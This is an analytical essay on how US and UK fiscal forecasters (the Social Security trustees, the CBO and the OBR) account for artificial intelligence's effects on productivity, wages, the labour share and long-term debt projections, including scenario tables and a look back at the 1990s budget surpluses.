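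Only about half of the difference between the rows comes from productivity. The rest comes from more or less favourable assumptions about prices, benefits and hours. Under the trustees' rule of thumb, each extra tenth of a percentage point of real wage growth shrinks the deficit by 0.19 per cent of payroll. By that rule, productivity growth of 1.93 per cent would by itself shrink the deficit to about 3.9 per cent of payroll, while growth of 1.33 per cent would raise it to about 5.0 per cent.

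Even with the fastest wage growth in the table, the reserves last only a year longer, because the extra growth has little time to accumulate. A modest AI boost would hardly change the decision Congress faces in the early 2030s.

A large enough boost to growth could eliminate the deficit. If the same rule held for much larger increases in wage growth, real wages would have to grow about 2.3 points faster, which means productivity growth of just under 4 per cent a year. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because each extra point of growth reduces the deficit by less than the one before. Moll and Imas, who argue against explosive growth, regard GDP growth of 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. If growth stayed at that rate until 2100 and wages kept up, most or all of the 75-year deficit would disappear. Even in the trustees' low-cost projection,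 GDP grows by only 2.5 per cent a year after 2035.

### What the actuaries say about AI

The actuaries' memorandum of June 2026 discusses artificial intelligence, but the trustees' annual report has no index entry for it and does not mention it in the chapter on economic assumptions.

Productivity rose by only 1.20 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, and the Social Security Administration describes two opposing views of what this slow growth implies. The economist Robert Gordon argues that electricity, the combustion engine and other inventions made growth between 1920 and 1970 unusually fast, and that nothing as powerful has appeared since or is likely to appear soon. Others add that education levels have stopped rising, which removes another source of growth. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors expect a rebound because of AI. In their view, growth is bound to look slow while companies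 are still investing in a new general-purpose technology and working out how to use it.

The actuaries see an "emerging consensus" that AI is a general-purpose technology. They quote a 2025 study in which the National Academies, science advisers to the American government, write that AI could raise productivity growth substantially in the coming decade. But the actuaries find no consensus on how large the effect will be or how long it will last. If AI boosts productivity for a time, they write, it will help lift growth from its recent slow pace to "the higher long-run average growth assumed by the Trustees".

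The trustees assume productivity growth of 1.63 per cent a year, which is 0.43 points above growth in the last complete business cycle. Something has to make up the difference, and AI is a good candidate. It therefore makes the existing assumption more believable without raising it. One could say that the trustees already include an unlabelled AI effect of about 0.4 points a year. That would be fairly generous by the standards of the task-based estimates, especially since it lasts until 2100.

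However, productivity growth has already recovered. The Social Security Administration estimates that productivity rose by 1.80 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, faster than the trustees assume for the future. The actuaries are wary of these years because the pandemic distorted them and the business cycle is incomplete. Still, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board think the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. If they are right, growth returned to its average without much help from AI, and any boost from AI would raise it above that average.

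The actuaries also do not say how large an AI effect would have to be before they changed the 1.63 per cent figure. They keep it after a slow decade because they regard that as a temporary departure from the average, and they would also keep it after a moderately fast one, which they would regard as a return to the average.

### Do past trends already include technologies like AI?

The actuaries say that future innovations are "extremely difficult to foresee", so they rely on long historical trends and adjust them for foreseeable differences between past and future. Karen Glenn, the chief actuary, certifies that the assumptions are reasonable given past experience and future expectations.

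There is a good case for using the past average. Growth from 1959 to 2024 already reflects a steady supply of major inventions, including the computer, the internet and the mobile phone, and new ones would be needed just to keep growth at that level. Adding AI on top of the trend would therefore count technology twice, unless AI raised productivity more than earlier inventions did.

If AI added one percentage point to annual growth for ten years and nothing afterwards, the 75-year average would rise by only 0.13 points, well within the trustees' range. A boom in the first decade would still help the pension fund more than one would expect from the average, because wages and payroll would stay higher for the remaining 65 years.

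But the defence holds only if AI is the same kind of technology as the computer. In every year of the historical record, people did nearly all of the economy's intellectual work, and growth depended on how much better their tools became. With advanced AI, that would no longer be true. In models such as Korinek and Suh's, growth follows a different process once machines can replace workers, and an average of the past contains no information about that process. The actuaries classify AI as a general-purpose technology without arguing that AI that can replace workers is unlikely before 2100.

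The method would also respond slowly to a sudden change in productivity growth. With a 65-year average, ten years in which productivity grew one percentage point faster would raise the result by 0.15 points. Ten years of 5 per cent growth, which would be the fastest decade in American history, would raise it by about half a point, to little more than 2 per cent.

The trustees do depart from the past when they find the evidence convincing. In 2026 they lowered their birth rate assumption because they no longer expected a return to historical averages. They also assume unemployment of 4.5 per cent, although the average over the last six business cycles was about 5.5 per cent, because they believe the labour market has changed structurally. Births had been falling for years before the trustees changed their assumption, but productivity statistics will show no comparable trend for human-level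 AI until after it arrives, so a rule that requires such a trend cannot anticipate it.

### Jobs and the labour share

The projection's assumptions about work are further from most AI scenarios than its productivity figure is. In the intermediate projection, unemployment rises from 4.3 per cent in 2025 to 4.6 per cent in 2027, then settles at 4.5 per cent for the rest of the century. In the high-cost projection, it peaks at 6.6 per cent because of an ordinary recession. The trustees also expect a larger share of people at any given age to work or look for work than today, mainly because people will live longer. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, by contrast, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. The actuaries ask on one slide whether AI might change employment trends across occupations, but they leave the question open.

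The labour share matters more for the scheme, because Social Security taxes wages, not profits. The trustees measure it as the pay of employees plus the income of the self-employed, divided by GDP. It averaged 62.1 per cent between 1969 and 2019, and 60.4 per cent in the last business cycle of that period. The Social Security Administration estimates it at 58.0 per cent for 2025. The trustees project that it will climb to 61.2 per cent by 2035 and stay there. Even in the high-cost projection, it recovers to 60.5 per cent.

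Their reason is that they believe the shares of labour and capital "tend toward stable proportions in the long run". This was a standard view in economics for decades, and labour's share fluctuates with the business cycle, so some recovery is plausible. But labour's share fell by an average of 0.21 per cent a year between 1974 and 2024, and by 0.34 per cent a year in the second half of that period. In many AI scenarios it falls much faster. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it falls by a quarter before 2031.

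A rise in the labour share from 58.0 to 61.2 per cent over ten years adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to wage growth. The trustees expect average real earnings to grow by 1.72 per cent a year until 2035, so almost a third of that growth comes from this rise. If the labour share stayed at its 2025 level, payroll in 2035 would be about 5 per cent smaller for the same GDP. A pension bill of 16 per cent of payroll would then be nearly 17 per cent, until lower wages reduced new pensions.

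If labour's share kept falling by 0.21 per cent a year after 2035, real wages would grow by about 0.9 per cent a year instead of 1.14. By the trustees' rule of thumb, the 75-year balance would worsen by roughly 0.4 per cent of payroll, which would cancel most of the gain from productivity growth of 1.93 per cent. An AI that raised output modestly while shifting income towards capital might therefore improve Social Security's finances very little.

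AI's effect on the highest wages would also matter. In 2026 workers pay Social Security tax only on the first $184,500 of earnings. The trustees assume that about 82.5 per cent of covered earnings will remain below this limit. That share fell substantially between 1983 and 2000, as the highest wages grew faster than the rest. If AI had a similar effect, a smaller share of total wages would be taxable. According to the Social Security Administration, each percentage-point change in the taxable share changes the 75-year balance by about 0.13 per cent of payroll.

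### The 2026 revision and its critics

In 2026 the trustees did not change their long-run productivity growth figure, but they raised their forecast of average growth from 2025 to 2035 by 0.05 percentage points, to 1.62 per cent a year. They raised their forecast of growth in average real earnings over the same decade by much more, from 1.44 to 1.72 per cent. The Social Security Administration estimates that together these changes improve the 75-year balance by 0.10 per cent of payroll.

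The trustees give little support for their stronger assumptions. They cite updated economic data and an "improved outlook" for productivity and earnings, and do not mention AI as a cause. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) lists the stronger assumptions among the improvements without disputing them.

Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, a brief from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, is not persuaded by the trustees' decision to assume both faster near-term productivity growth and higher death rates. She points out that the actuaries, in their memorandum, give arguments for and against faster productivity growth, take no side, and conclude that it is too early to know what AI will do. The trustees still raised their near-term figure to well above the 1.3 per cent that the Congressional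 Budget Office projects for almost the same years. She thinks the two changes mask the full effect of lower birth rates and immigration on the deficit, which rose from 3.82 to 4.42 per cent of payroll but would have reached about 4.6 per cent without the changes.

Munnell is right that the trustees explain too little. If AI is part of the improved outlook, they should say how much it contributes. But the new productivity figure is easy to defend, since it is below the growth rate of the past six years. The jump in earnings growth deserves more scrutiny because it is more than five times as large as the change in productivity growth, so most of it must come from somewhere else. The most likely source is the labour share, because the trustees kept their 2035 target of 61.2 per cent, and the lower the share starts, the faster wages have to rise to reach it.

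Critics of the trustees' long-run figures usually say they are too high. Every few years an independent technical panel reviews the trustees' assumptions for the Social Security Advisory Board. The 2015 panel recommended keeping assumed productivity growth at 1.68 per cent, the trustees' figure at the time. The 2019 panel found 1.63 per cent too high and recommended 1.55. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) notes that real wages have grown by only about 0.9 per cent a year over the past two decades, compared with the 1.14 per cent that the trustees assume after 2035.

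Some other forecasters are slightly more optimistic. For roughly 2035 to 2055, the Social Security Administration cites projections of business productivity growth of 2.04 per cent from S&P Global and 2.13 per cent from Moody's Analytics. The actuaries' formula converts these to 1.67 and 1.74 per cent for the whole economy. The highest figure the actuaries cite is the White House budget office's 2.41 per cent for 2035, the last year of its projection. It is the only one of these figures above the trustees' range, but it is still far below the roughly 4 per cent that would close the pension deficit.

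## The US Congressional Budget Office: a small AI allowance and the memory of the 1990s

The Social Security trustees use AI to defend a productivity figure they already had. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates AI's effect separately, and expects it to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth until 2036. The White House expects far faster growth than CBO does, and several groups of economists have calculated how fast growth would have to be to stop government debt from rising.

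### An allowance of 0.1 points

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) traces the number to CBO's February 2026 budget outlook. The number applies to TFP in business outside farming, which makes up about three-quarters of the economy. CBO (2025) describes a growth model of the same type as the OBR's, so AI enters as better technology and not as extra labour.

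An extra 0.1 points in three-quarters of the economy adds about 0.075 points to GDP growth directly, or 0.75 per cent over ten years. Higher productivity also attracts investment, which brings the total to about 1 per cent. This matches the outlook's projection that output in 2036 will be 1 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, as reported in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026). The direct effect is almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year.

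The AI allowance has little effect on the budget. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses CBO's rules of thumb to estimate that 0.1 points of productivity growth is worth roughly $300 billion over ten years. That is little more than 1 per cent of the $24.4 trillion total deficit that CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) gives for 2027 to 2036.

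CBO's director, Swagel (2026), in *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, gave the Senate these estimates of potential growth, meaning growth in what the economy can produce with its workers and capital fully employed:

| Period | Potential GDP growth a year | Growth of labour force | Growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 1974–1981 | 3.1% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 1982–1990 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
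| 1991–2001 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 2002–2007 | 2.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 2008–2025 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 2026–2030 | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 2031–2036 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

CBO expects output per worker to grow more slowly after 2030 than before, even though firms should be using AI much more widely by then. In its projection, other forces more than offset whatever AI adds to growth in the 2030s.

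CSIS thinks even this may be too optimistic. Output per hour has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022, compared with 1.3 per cent between 2013 and 2019, but CSIS attributes the improvement to companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. It tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, and none predicted where productivity had accelerated by 2024. CSIS calculates that the government could have to borrow $2.2 trillion more over a decade if the improvement is temporary.

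The evidence on industries is useful, and it fits what Carollo and colleagues found at the Federal Reserve Board. The $2.2 trillion figure is less convincing. By CSIS's own rule of thumb, a sum that large requires an error of about 0.7 points a year, seven times the AI allowance. CBO also does not seem to have extrapolated the recent pace, since it projects growth of only 1.4 to 1.6 per cent in output per worker. And industry data up to 2024 are very weak evidence of what AI will do by 2036.

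CBO's method for making its baseline is a better explanation for the small number. CBO (2026) says it develops its projections to "fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes". Suppose there is an 86 per cent chance that AI adds 0.1 points a year and a 14 per cent chance that it adds 2 points, which is close to the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues. The middle outcome is still 0.1 points, but the average is almost 0.4. A forecaster could therefore take advanced AI seriously and still publish a baseline that barely includes it. Using the middle outcome seems a fair way to construct a baseline, but Congress would then need a second projection to learn about the 14 per cent chance of a much larger effect.

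The forecast is also a year old. CBO completed it on 3 December 2025, so it does not reflect anything AI developers achieved in 2026.

### The allowance after 2036

CBO's long-term projection has federal debt rising from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 120 per cent in 2036 and 175 per cent in 2056. Business TFP grows by an average of 1.1 per cent a year over the three decades. According to Dynan and colleagues, CBO has not publicly said how much of that growth comes from AI after the first ten years.

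If the boost ends in 2036, the economy stays about 1 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. If it continues at the same rate, the economy is about 3 per cent larger by 2056. That larger gain would lower the ratio of debt to GDP by about 8 percentage points, an estimate scaled down from Dynan and colleagues' results for a bigger boost.

So the missing detail hardly matters if AI's effect is as small as CBO thinks, but it matters a great deal if AI keeps improving, because under both possibilities the AI of 2050 adds no more to annual growth than the AI of 2030.

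### What CBO said about AI in 2024

Fourteen months before the February outlook, CBO published a report on AI and the federal budget that did not estimate the effect. The House Budget Committee (2024) commissioned the report and called it a "qualitative analysis". The report compared AI's potential to that of the steam engine and electrification, but CBO (2024) considered the size, timing and even direction of the budget effects uncertain.

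The report covers two ways AI could affect the budget, one of which is through adoption across the economy. *AI Adoption May Reshape U.S. Economy and Federal Budget, CBO Report Finds* (Werner, 2024) summarises the main effects of adoption: higher profits and wages would raise tax revenue, heavy investment in AI could temporarily reduce firms' taxable income, and displaced workers might need government support.

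The other route is the government's own use of AI. Tax inspectors could use it to catch more evasion, and agencies could use it to detect improper payments in Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security, though fraudsters could use it too. Federal programmes might also provide better services but cost more, because AI could create new things worth buying.

CBO understandably did not add up these effects, since some raise the deficit and others lower it, and only about 5 per cent of American businesses made significant use of AI in 2024. But the February 2026 baseline quantifies AI mainly as a productivity gain, with little sign of the disruption that the earlier report discussed. In Swagel's figures, unemployment falls to 4.2 per cent in 2032. Wages and salaries stay at about 42 per cent of GDP until 2036, while domestic corporate profits drop from 11.1 to about 10 per cent. If AI shifted income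 from workers to the owners of capital, the wage share would probably fall and the profit share would rise.

CBO's sensitivity report of April 2026 does not fill the gap. It contains four economic scenarios, each of which increases the ten-year deficit by between $166 billion and $379 billion. The largest increase is about 1.6 per cent of the projected total. An AI boom or a collapse in the wage share would fall outside this narrow range.

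### The White House's 3 per cent

The Trump administration expects much faster growth than CBO. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, CBO forecasts growth of 1.8 per cent a year through 2036, and the administration forecasts 3.0 per cent. After ten years, the economy would be about 12 per cent larger at the higher rate. The forecasts already differ for 2026. The American Action Forum reports that the White House budget office forecast 3.2 per cent for that year, CBO 2.2 per cent and the Federal Reserve 2.3 per cent.

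The Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) says AI "appears to be a significant part" of the administration's calculation, but this is a commentator's reading, not an official breakdown. The administration also expects its tax cuts and deregulation to raise growth. If AI explained the whole gap of 1.2 points, the White House would be assuming an effect on GDP growth at least twelve times as large as CBO's.

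CBO projects that the labour force will grow by only 0.4 per cent a year, so GDP growth of 3 per cent would require output per worker to grow by 2.6 per cent a year, whatever the cause. US output per worker did not grow that fast even between 1950 and 1973.

Still, the administration's number is not far-fetched as a possible outcome, though it is very optimistic as a central forecast. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) puts a two-thirds chance on nominal GDP, which includes inflation, growing by an average of between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent a year up to the end of 2036. Real growth of 3 per cent with 2 per cent inflation would be just inside the upper limit.

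It is harder to accept together with the administration's view of interest rates. In a news report on the outlook, Lawder and Cowan write that productivity gains from AI are central to the White House's case for lower rates, and that Kevin Warsh made the same case as nominee for chair of the Federal Reserve. They argue that an economy able to produce more can grow without inflation. That may hold for a few years, but over longer periods CBO assumes that faster TFP growth raises interest rates by roughly the same amount, because the return on investment goes up. The administration projects that the deficit will halve in ten years, which requires both high growth and low interest rates.

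### How much growth would stabilise the debt?

Dynan and colleagues start from CBO's baseline, in which debt is now 101 per cent of GDP, and add thirty years of faster TFP growth on top of CBO's allowance for AI. Elmendorf, one of the three co-authors, directed CBO from 2009 to 2015. He told The Center Square that he has seen no sign of Congress seriously considering how AI will affect taxes and spending.

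| Extra TFP growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| None (CBO baseline) | – | 175 |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| 0.5 points | Workers and owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |
| 1 point | Workers and owners of capital in the richest fifth | 81 |

Greater inequality reduces the debt in this calculation, because the richest fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for all households. A shift in income from labour to capital increases it. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15 per cent of the extra capital income, so doubling the growth boost from 0.5 to 1 percentage point does not reduce the debt further if owners of capital receive all of it.

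Based on interpolation between the rows, keeping debt at today's level would take an extra 0.8 points of TFP growth a year if the gains went to workers and owners in the richest fifth, and about 1 point if everyone shared them. That extra growth is eight to ten times CBO's allowance and would have to last thirty years. Among the task-based estimates, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points comes fairly close, but it covers only a decade.

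Even these results depend on Congress letting most government spending shrink relative to the economy. In the first scenario, debt ends up 39 points below the baseline. Non-interest spending accounts for 30 of those points, extra revenue for 2, and the combined effect of higher GDP and interest rates on existing debt for 7. Spending grows more slowly than the economy mainly because pensions lag behind wages and because budgets for defence, research, transport and similar programmes grow only with inflation for the first ten years.

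Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would accept this, because most spending categories outside the big pension and health programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades. If Congress kept non-interest spending at its baseline share of GDP, roughly 9 of the 39 points would remain. The OBR's calculations for Britain have the same weakness.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, look at the next ten years instead. They find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 per cent of GDP. They then consider what might be peculiar to AI:

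- people live longer and draw pensions and health care for more years
- displaced workers claim income support
- income moves from wages to more lightly taxed capital
- interest rates rise
- an AI arms race pushes up defence spending

Together, these five offsets could cancel more than half of the gain, which would leave the deficit at 4 per cent of GDP or more. As a rough guide, when debt equals one year's GDP, the debt ratio stops rising if the deficit as a percentage of GDP is about equal to the growth rate of nominal GDP. CBO expects nominal growth of a little under 4 per cent, and a productivity boom would add to that, so the debt ratio might roughly level off even with all five offsets. Harris and colleagues are right that AI would not eliminate the deficit, but the government can stabilise the debt ratio while still running one.

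The magazine Reason (2026) is more pessimistic. One extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036, but the 2036 gain would cover only a fifth of a projected $4.4 trillion deficit. That projection assumes that policies set to end under current law will continue. The same revenue would cover more than a quarter of the $3.1 trillion deficit that CBO itself projects for 2036.

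None of these calculations covers an economy in which machines can do most jobs. In the most disruptive scenario from Dynan and colleagues, unemployment is 2 percentage points higher, labour force participation 4 points lower and GDP 35 per cent larger after thirty years. If labour now receives 60 per cent of national income and gets none of the increase, its share falls to about 44 per cent by 2056. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it falls almost that far by 2030. The rule linking interest rates to growth may also not hold when growth is much faster, since CBO applied it to a change of only half a percentage point. If GDP grew by 10 per cent a year, the debt ratio would depend almost entirely on whether interest rates kept up.

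### The boom of the 1990s and the missing surpluses

American budget forecasters have been through a technology boom before. Between 1987 and 1995, personal computers were already common in offices, but productivity grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year. Productivity growth then accelerated, and Reason estimates that it ran about one percentage point above its long-run trend until 2005. CSIS puts output growth between 1995 and 2000 at about 5 per cent a year, compared with a norm of 3 per cent.

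Forecasters were slow to recognise the boom of the late 1990s. In January 1997, CBO still expected long-run economic growth of little more than 2 per cent a year and a deficit of roughly $120 billion in 1998, but the government ran a surplus of $69 billion that year. CBO raised its growth assumption in steps, to about 3 per cent by January 2001, when the boom was nearly over. It then projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011, enough to pay off all redeemable government debt by 2006.

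That month Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that faster productivity growth had made room for a tax cut. He also suggested limiting the cut if the surpluses fell short. Congress passed a large tax cut that spring without such a limit. The budget was in deficit by 2002, and over the ten years the government borrowed about $6 trillion instead of saving $5.6 trillion.

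Output per hour was still rising quickly when the surpluses disappeared, so weak productivity was not at first the reason the forecasts were wrong. By CBO's later accounting, new laws caused nearly three-quarters of the swing of almost $12 trillion. Tax cuts cost nearly $3 trillion. Most of the rest went on wars, a new drug benefit for pensioners, other domestic spending, the stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis, and interest on the resulting debt.

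Economic and estimating errors explain the remaining quarter or so, a little over $3 trillion. They came partly from two recessions, in 2001 and from late 2007 to 2009, and partly from a misjudgement about revenue. In the late 1990s tax receipts had grown much faster than the economy, partly because investors were selling shares at a large profit and employees were cashing in stock options. CBO assumed that much of the extra revenue would last. When share prices fell, taxes on capital gains dropped by more than half between 2000 and 2002.

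Productivity growth slowed after 2005, and the 2001 growth assumption proved too high. CBO now estimates that the economy's potential grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 2002 to 2007 and by 2.0 per cent a year after that. But this error accounts for only part of that last quarter, along with two recessions and a stock market crash.

The episode gives CBO a good reason not to count on revenue from AI before it arrives. Forecasters had correctly recognised a productivity boom by 2001, but the budget projection still failed. The danger is similar today because enthusiasm about AI can push up share prices, and with them tax receipts, long before AI raises productivity. A small AI allowance in the baseline at least makes it harder for Congress to spend the proceeds early.

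It is a much weaker reason for leaving large AI effects out of the alternative scenarios, since Congress does not use those to decide whether a bill is affordable. The 1990s are also a limited guide to how large the effects could be, because computers left most intellectual work to people. CBO's slow response in those years did the budget little harm because the surprise was a surplus. But if AI moved income from wages to capital, a forecaster who waited for the data could be late to notice that the tax base was shrinking.

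## The UK Office for Budget Responsibility: an explicit AI estimate within historical limits

CBO has not said how much AI adds to growth after 2036. Britain's OBR expects a slightly larger AI effect than CBO does and carries it through a 50-year projection. But even in the OBR's most optimistic productivity scenario, growth only returns to a rate it used to treat as normal.

### A baseline of 1.4 per cent

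In the July 2026 baseline, productivity grows by 1.0 per cent a year at first and by 1.5 per cent from about 2040, an average of 1.4 per cent over the half-century. The OBR projects that TFP growth will rise from 0.8 to 1.0 per cent a year during the ten-year transition. The contribution from business capital rises by about the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points by the early 2040s.

The OBR says TFP grows faster because the damage from Brexit fades and AI contributes more as it spreads. By 2030-31, AI adds about 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth. If AI also explained the whole rise in TFP growth after that, it would add about 0.4 points a year from 2040 to 2076.

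Larger cuts elsewhere have outweighed this AI effect. An earlier 50-year projection in the OBR's *Productivity growth long term* put productivity growth at 1.8 per cent a year, between the nineteenth- and twentieth-century averages. The OBR also cut its medium-term assumption from around 2.2 to 1¼ per cent over ten years, according to its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*. Its November 2025 *Economic and fiscal outlook* lowered the assumption further, to 1.0 per cent. Without AI, the November figure would have been about 0.8 per cent.

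The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* documents the long run of overly high forecasts that preceded the cuts. That record gives the OBR good reason to be wary of forecasting another recovery. But it is a weak guide to how the OBR should treat AI, because the errors came mainly from expecting growth to return towards its rate before the 2008 financial crisis, not from overestimating a new technology.

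### Where the 0.2 points come from

*Forecasting productivity* (2025), the OBR's Briefing Paper No. 9, estimates in its central case that AI adds 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. In the alternative cases, AI adds less than 0.1 points or up to 0.8 points.

The OBR based these figures on the economic literature and its own analysis, which includes an estimate of how AI could affect British workers. Annex B of the paper separates work that AI could take over (substitution) from work in which it could make people more productive (complementarity). The OBR estimates that, over ten years, about 10 per cent of the labour force could be exposed to substitution, and AI could complement the work of another 30 per cent.

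Putting these shares into Acemoglu's formula gives a rough check. If 40 per cent of GDP comes from exposed tasks, instead of his 20 per cent, and his other inputs stay the same, TFP rises by 1.3 per cent over ten years, or 0.13 per cent a year. In the OBR's growth model, that adds about 0.2 percentage points to labour productivity growth. The central estimate is therefore roughly what would follow if AI affected twice as much work as Acemoglu thinks, but saved no more on each task and never became cheaper to install.

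The OBR's central estimate is cautious. Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD estimate that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to Britain's labour productivity growth. The OBR's figure is half the lowest of these, even though the OECD estimates leave out any progress in language models since 2023. The OBR expects AI to raise productivity less over five years than computers and communications technology did before 2008.

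The OBR's split between substitution and complementarity may be optimistic. The British government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* uses ratings from the International Monetary Fund, which put about half of exposed workers in jobs where AI is more likely to help them and half in jobs where it may do the work itself. The OBR's figures imply three-quarters complementarity and one-quarter substitution. The IMF's ratings depend partly on whether society would let AI work unsupervised, so they could change even if the technology did not. The split matters for the budget because substitution tends to move income from wages to profits.

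Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR expects most of AI's effect to come in the second half of the decade, so AI's contribution would be largest just as the ten-year estimate ends. The OBR accepts that the effect could grow after its five-year forecast, and cites research in which AI substitutes for a greater share of work beyond ten years. But the baseline of its 50-year projection keeps TFP growth at 1.0 per cent for the last 35 years.

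A practical reason for keeping the central figure low is that a more generous AI estimate would let ministers spend money that might never arrive, much as Congress did with the projected surpluses of 2001. If productivity growth turned out half a point below the central forecast, borrowing could be around £40 billion higher by 2030-31, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget. On that basis, an AI boost of 0.2 points that failed to appear would add roughly £16 billion to borrowing. That is more than the £15 billion margin by which the government is on course to meet its main fiscal target in 2029-30.

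### Scenarios taken from past eras

As in the American case, this is a reason for caution in the central forecast but not in the alternative scenarios. The OBR bases those scenarios on TFP growth in two periods of recent British history, extending each rate to 2075-76.

| | Lower productivity | Baseline | Higher productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run TFP growth a year | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Period with similar TFP growth | Since 2009 | – | Three decades before the financial crisis |
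| Average productivity growth a year | About 0.2% | 1.4% | About 1.8% |
| GDP in 2075-76, compared with baseline | About 35% lower | – | Almost 17% higher |
| Public debt in 2075-76 (% of GDP) | Rises almost 2½ times as fast as in baseline | About 300 | About 180 |

The OBR included the higher scenario partly to allow for a stronger AI effect. But average growth in that scenario is about 1.8 per cent, the same as in the OBR's earlier central projection, which suggests that the scenario leaves little room for anything new.

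The OBR's upper estimate of AI's effect, an extra 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, fits within its range of scenarios only if the boost is temporary. Ten years of it would make GDP about 8 per cent larger, but 45 years, from 2030-31 to 2075-76, would make GDP more than 40 per cent larger. The baseline already includes 0.2 to 0.4 points a year from AI, so GDP would end up roughly 20 to 30 per cent above the baseline, compared with 17 per cent in the higher scenario.

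AI's boost to growth might fade. Growth slowed again after electrification and the computing boom, and most of the ten-year estimates that the OBR drew on describe a one-off gain from adopting a technology. But a forecaster who expects AI to keep improving would expect further gains, and would need a separate reason to assume that the boost fades.

The OBR also illustrates the range by generation, and each scenario resembles some part of the twentieth century. In the baseline, someone born in 1991 sees GDP per person almost triple over an average lifetime. The improvement is nearly as large as for someone born in 1961 if productivity is higher, and as small as for someone born in 1901 if it is lower.

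British history would justify a wider range. Output per hour grew by about 2½ per cent a year between 1975 and 2007. The higher scenario repeats the TFP growth of roughly those decades but not the growth in capital that accompanied it, so productivity grows by only 1.8 per cent a year. From 1946 to 1973 productivity grew by 3¾ per cent a year. If it grew at that rate until 2075-76, GDP would be about 2.8 times its baseline level. The OBR can reasonably doubt that expanding trade and mass production will contribute to growth as they did after the war, but Britain sustained that rate for a generation with people doing all the intellectual work.

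In the oldest era in the OBR's data, from 1761 to 1800, output per hour shrank by about a quarter of a per cent a year as the Industrial Revolution was beginning. It has grown consistently since the early 1800s, so a forecaster in 1800 who relied on the previous forty years would have wrongly projected decline. The OBR acknowledged in November 2025 that eras are easier to identify in hindsight than to characterise while they are happening, which is a good argument for including at least one scenario not based on the past.

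Statisticians also revise estimates of past productivity growth. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics published a new method for counting working hours that allows for more annual leave. According to the OBR, this raises estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent a year, an increase three times the size of the central AI estimate. In the OBR's growth model, the revision would add about 0.4 percentage points to TFP growth in those years, so a scenario based on that period would be much less pessimistic than the current one.

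The effect on the budget would be smaller if hours kept falling. Output per worker, which matters more for earnings and tax, grew by 0.7 per cent a year on the new figures and 0.6 per cent on the old ones. The OBR finished its October forecast before the new figures came out and plans to consider them in the next one.

### What if wages fell to a fifth of GDP?

The productivity scenarios change the size of the economy but not the division between wages and profits. The OBR's labour-share illustration instead halves the wage share to 20 per cent of GDP and leaves GDP unchanged. Because the government taxes profits more lightly than wages, its tax revenue falls by 3.8 per cent of GDP by 2075-76, from 38 to about 34 per cent.

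The baseline keeps the wage share constant. The OBR defends this by noting that labour's share of British income, defined more broadly than wages and salaries, has stayed close to 55 per cent for forty years, while computers and the internet spread. Earlier general-purpose technologies destroyed jobs too, but they raised wages in existing jobs and had little overall effect on labour's share. To have a different effect, AI would have to replace more work than it creates. The OBR cites the economists Drozd and Tavares, who suggested in 2024 that this could happen because earlier technologies automated tasks that were already heavily mechanised.

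In Acemoglu's framework, which the OBR uses here, AI's overall effect on workers could be positive or negative, because AI can also create new jobs or make existing workers more valuable. The OBR places a halving of the wage share at the upper end of the published scenarios.

Wages could fall that far without any change in GDP if employers gained bargaining power. The OBR expects earnings to grow 1.7 percentage points a year faster than consumer prices, which would more than double real pay between 2030-31 and 2075-76. If everyone kept their job but total pay came out at half its baseline level, the average worker would earn less than a tenth more than at the start, and nearly all of the 45 years of growth would go to profits. That would be an extraordinary change in the labour market, since AI would have to weaken workers' position enormously without making firms any more productive.

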